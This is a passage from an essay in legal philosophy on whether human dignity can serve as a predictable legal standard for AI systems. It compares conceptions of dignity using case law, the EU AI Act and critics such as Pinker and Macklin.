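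Small changes to the facts often affect the verdicts more than the choice of conception does. If the benefits office adds clear reasons and a quick human review, equal rank and the ban on instrumental use probably permit the refusal. If the chatbot pleads with the man to stay, autonomy and the ban on instrumental use forbid it. If poor patients get only the care robot while paying patients get human carers, equal rank forbids it and autonomy probably does too. A developer will usually get a useful answer by asking whether users can leave, contest a decision and get the same treatment as others, but will not get one by asking whether "companion chatbots" violate dignity.

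The test includes several systems because people argue about them, so Carozza's complaint about hard cases applies to it. It also makes each conception look more uniform than it is. On Frydman's view of payment, for example, the €100 might make emotion recognition a forbidden instrumental use.

A single system can also improve one aspect of a person's dignity while damaging another. *Digital Dignity* (Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley, 2024) adopts the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's distinction between condition dignity, which is roughly basic well-being, and status dignity, a person's equal worth. Software that pays benefits within a minute improves condition dignity, but it may damage status dignity if it also scores every applicant for dishonesty. The distinction helps describe the problem, but a judge would still have to decide which kind of dignity matters more.

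### Can lawyers choose between the conceptions?

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave sceptics a reason to think that no method will ever settle what dignity means. If two people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, they agree on what would settle the question. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may not. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if it expresses approval, has several parts that people can rank differently, and remains open to change as circumstances change. Its rival users must also know that others dispute their use, and must trace the concept back to a shared example.

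Dignity meets most of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. The hardest to meet is the need for a shared example, although the crimes of the Nazis may serve as a shared example of dignity's denial. But Gallie was describing arguments that no one has the authority to settle. When a constitutional court adopts a conception of dignity, lawyers in that country can rely on it, even if philosophers think it is the wrong one. McCrudden similarly accepts that dignity stops being "impossibly vague" within a coherent community of interpretation, such as Catholic social teaching or social democracy, but he doubts that any of these could serve all courts.

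A national court has an easier task, since it needs a conception of dignity for only one legal system. Germany has come closest to one with the object formula, despite its circularity. But the Constitutional Court required contempt in 1970 and had dropped that requirement by 2004. The judges who upheld Bonn's ban on the laser game also found a violation although nobody in the game was treated as an object. A German lawyer can therefore predict outcomes better than McCrudden's survey suggests, but those predictions remain uncertain.

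Judges can also avoid choosing between conceptions of dignity by finding dignity on both sides of a case. In 2004 a South African city asked for an order to evict people who were living on private land. The Constitutional Court connected both the owners' property rights and the occupiers' need for housing to dignity, and refused the eviction. McCrudden thinks this gives judges a common measure for interests that are otherwise hard to compare. This approach may have led to a humane result, but it would have given the city's lawyers little help in predicting that result.

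A legislature could decide what dignity means for judges, but the EU did not in the AI Act. Rueda and colleagues count six uses of "dignity" in the 2024 text and no definition. Teo (2025), in *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, finds the term's role "unclear and inconsistent". For example, the recitals cite dignity as a reason to ban social scoring but rely on the imbalance of power to explain the ban on emotion recognition at work. The inconsistency does little harm to companies checking what Article 5 forbids, because its bans do not use the word, but it matters more to judges who use the recitals to interpret unclear cases.

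### What precedent did for reasonable care

A vague legal standard can become predictable as courts apply it. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, which gives little guidance by itself. In 1932 Britain's highest court held that a maker of ginger beer could owe this duty to a consumer who said she had found a snail in the bottle. Later courts held that a cricket club was not liable when a ball hit a woman in the street, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. They also held that a learner driver had to drive as well as a competent one. After thousands of such decisions, lawyers can usually predict whether a client would be liable.

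Carozza observes that equality, reasonableness and proportionality are as open-ended as dignity. If lawyers can work with those, dignity's vagueness is not enough to support the sceptics' third premise. Sceptics can add that judges have fewer chances to make dignity precise. Courts hear negligence cases every day, and can adjust the damages when they find a breach. Where dignity is absolute, finding a violation is so drastic that judges rarely do it, and they often decide the case on another right instead.

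A closer comparison is the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which is also absolute. Its wording is vague, but the European Court of Human Rights has applied it through a numerical threshold that prisons can be designed to meet. The court first referred to dignity in *Tyrer* (1978), a case about a teenager whom police on the Isle of Man had beaten with a birch. By 2016, in *Muršić v. Croatia*, it would strongly presume a violation if a prisoner in a shared cell had less than three square metres of space.

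However, it took 38 years, and prison cells change more slowly than chatbots. By the time a court has decided ten cases about companion chatbots, companies may be selling something quite different. Precedents would last longer if they were about features rather than products. For example, a ruling that a company may not plead with users to keep them online would still be useful when the users are talking to a robot.

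The sceptics therefore overstate their case. Dignity alone already gives predictable answers about the worst systems, and courts could extend those answers to others. But courts have not yet done so for most uses of AI, so a company that wants certainty about a care robot or an AI judge will need a statute.

### Would other rights do the same work?

Some critics think dignity is unnecessary even where its meaning is clear. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it a useless concept that medical ethics could drop without losing anything. *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), published by the President's Council on Bioethics, summarises her argument that appeals to dignity are either slogans used in place of an argument or restatements of other principles, such as respect for a patient's autonomy.

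The psychologist Steven Pinker extends this criticism in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (The New Republic, 2008). He argues that judgments of dignity vary with time and place, that people willingly trade dignity for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy for their health, and that governments have used dignity to justify repression. He accepts that dwarf throwing might encourage people to mistreat others with dwarfism, but he wants evidence before the state bans it.

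The demand for evidence is reasonable, but the colonoscopy is a poor example because it concerns composure, which Rueda and colleagues call comportment dignity and distinguish from the intrinsic worth of every human being. A patient in an open-backed gown gives up some composure but keeps the same worth as the doctor. A reply in Public Discourse adds that people also trade away autonomy, for instance when they join the army, and nobody concludes that autonomy is trivial. Autonomy is not always a clearer standard than dignity, either. A judge deciding whether a man freely spent another 40 minutes with a chatbot that pleaded with him to stay will face many of the same difficulties as one applying dignity.

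The claim that dignity is redundant weakens the claim that it is vague. If dignity means no more than autonomy, a judge can apply it as predictably as autonomy. A critic can consistently call some uses of the word redundant and others empty, but can't call the same use both.

Other rights would settle most of the seven cases in the table. Data protection and the right to one's image cover the nudification tool, as the Dutch order against Grok shows. The right to a fair hearing and access to a court rule out a benefits refusal that nobody can contest. Privacy and employment law can address emotion recognition, and consumer law can address a manipulative chatbot. In the case of the AI judge, lawyers can base far more detailed arguments on the right to a fair trial than on dignity.

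The social score is less straightforward. If officials apply the same criteria to everyone, a citizen may struggle to prove discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. Privacy law can limit the data they collect, but a government might argue that the benefits outweigh the intrusion. The citizen's complaint is that the state has ranked people as people. If that is a claim about equality, then "equality" means much the same as Waldron's idea of dignity.

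Defining dignity as autonomy also leaves gaps. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* (2014) points out that if dignity were only autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate it. Adding a list of basic rights would solve much of the problem, but someone would still have to explain why those rights belong on the list. Germany, for example, recognizes a basic right to a subsistence minimum partly on the basis of dignity itself.

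Another gap concerns people who cannot make choices. *Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026) discusses three British infants with devastating brain damage, including Charlie Gard. The courts allowed doctors to withdraw life support, holding that further treatment would be an affront to the infants' dignity. Autonomy could hardly explain these rulings, since the infants had never been able to choose anything, and Ryan concedes that the leading accounts of dignity do not clearly support them either. Ryan proposes that treating someone with dignity means giving the morally important facts about them proper weight and acting accordingly.

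That proposal gives dignity a role that autonomy cannot fill, but it does not settle which facts matter or how much weight each should get. Ryan regards this flexibility as a strength, but it is a problem for a hospital that wants to know whether a robot may care for a patient in a coma, because two conscientious judges could follow the proposal and disagree.

Dignity may also help with harms that no individual can easily prove. Teo argues that rights designed for individual complaints are poorly suited to some effects of AI, such as how software shapes the choices people see. Each recommendation on a video app may be harmless, but together they influence what millions of people watch and think. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley believe dignity is useful for raising such questions but accept that it may have limited effect in court. Legislators can act on such concerns without the claimant and violation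 that a judge needs.

Dignity differs most clearly from the other rights when the reason for infringing them is very strong. Suppose the police think a suspect knows where a bomb is. They propose to generate nude images of his sister, who has done nothing wrong, and publish them unless he talks. If she could rely only on privacy, a court would test the plan for proportionality, and with hundreds of lives at stake the police might win. Under the German guarantee of dignity, their lawyers could predict without any precedent about AI that they would lose, because they would be using her as a tool and could not justify it by the lives they hoped to save.
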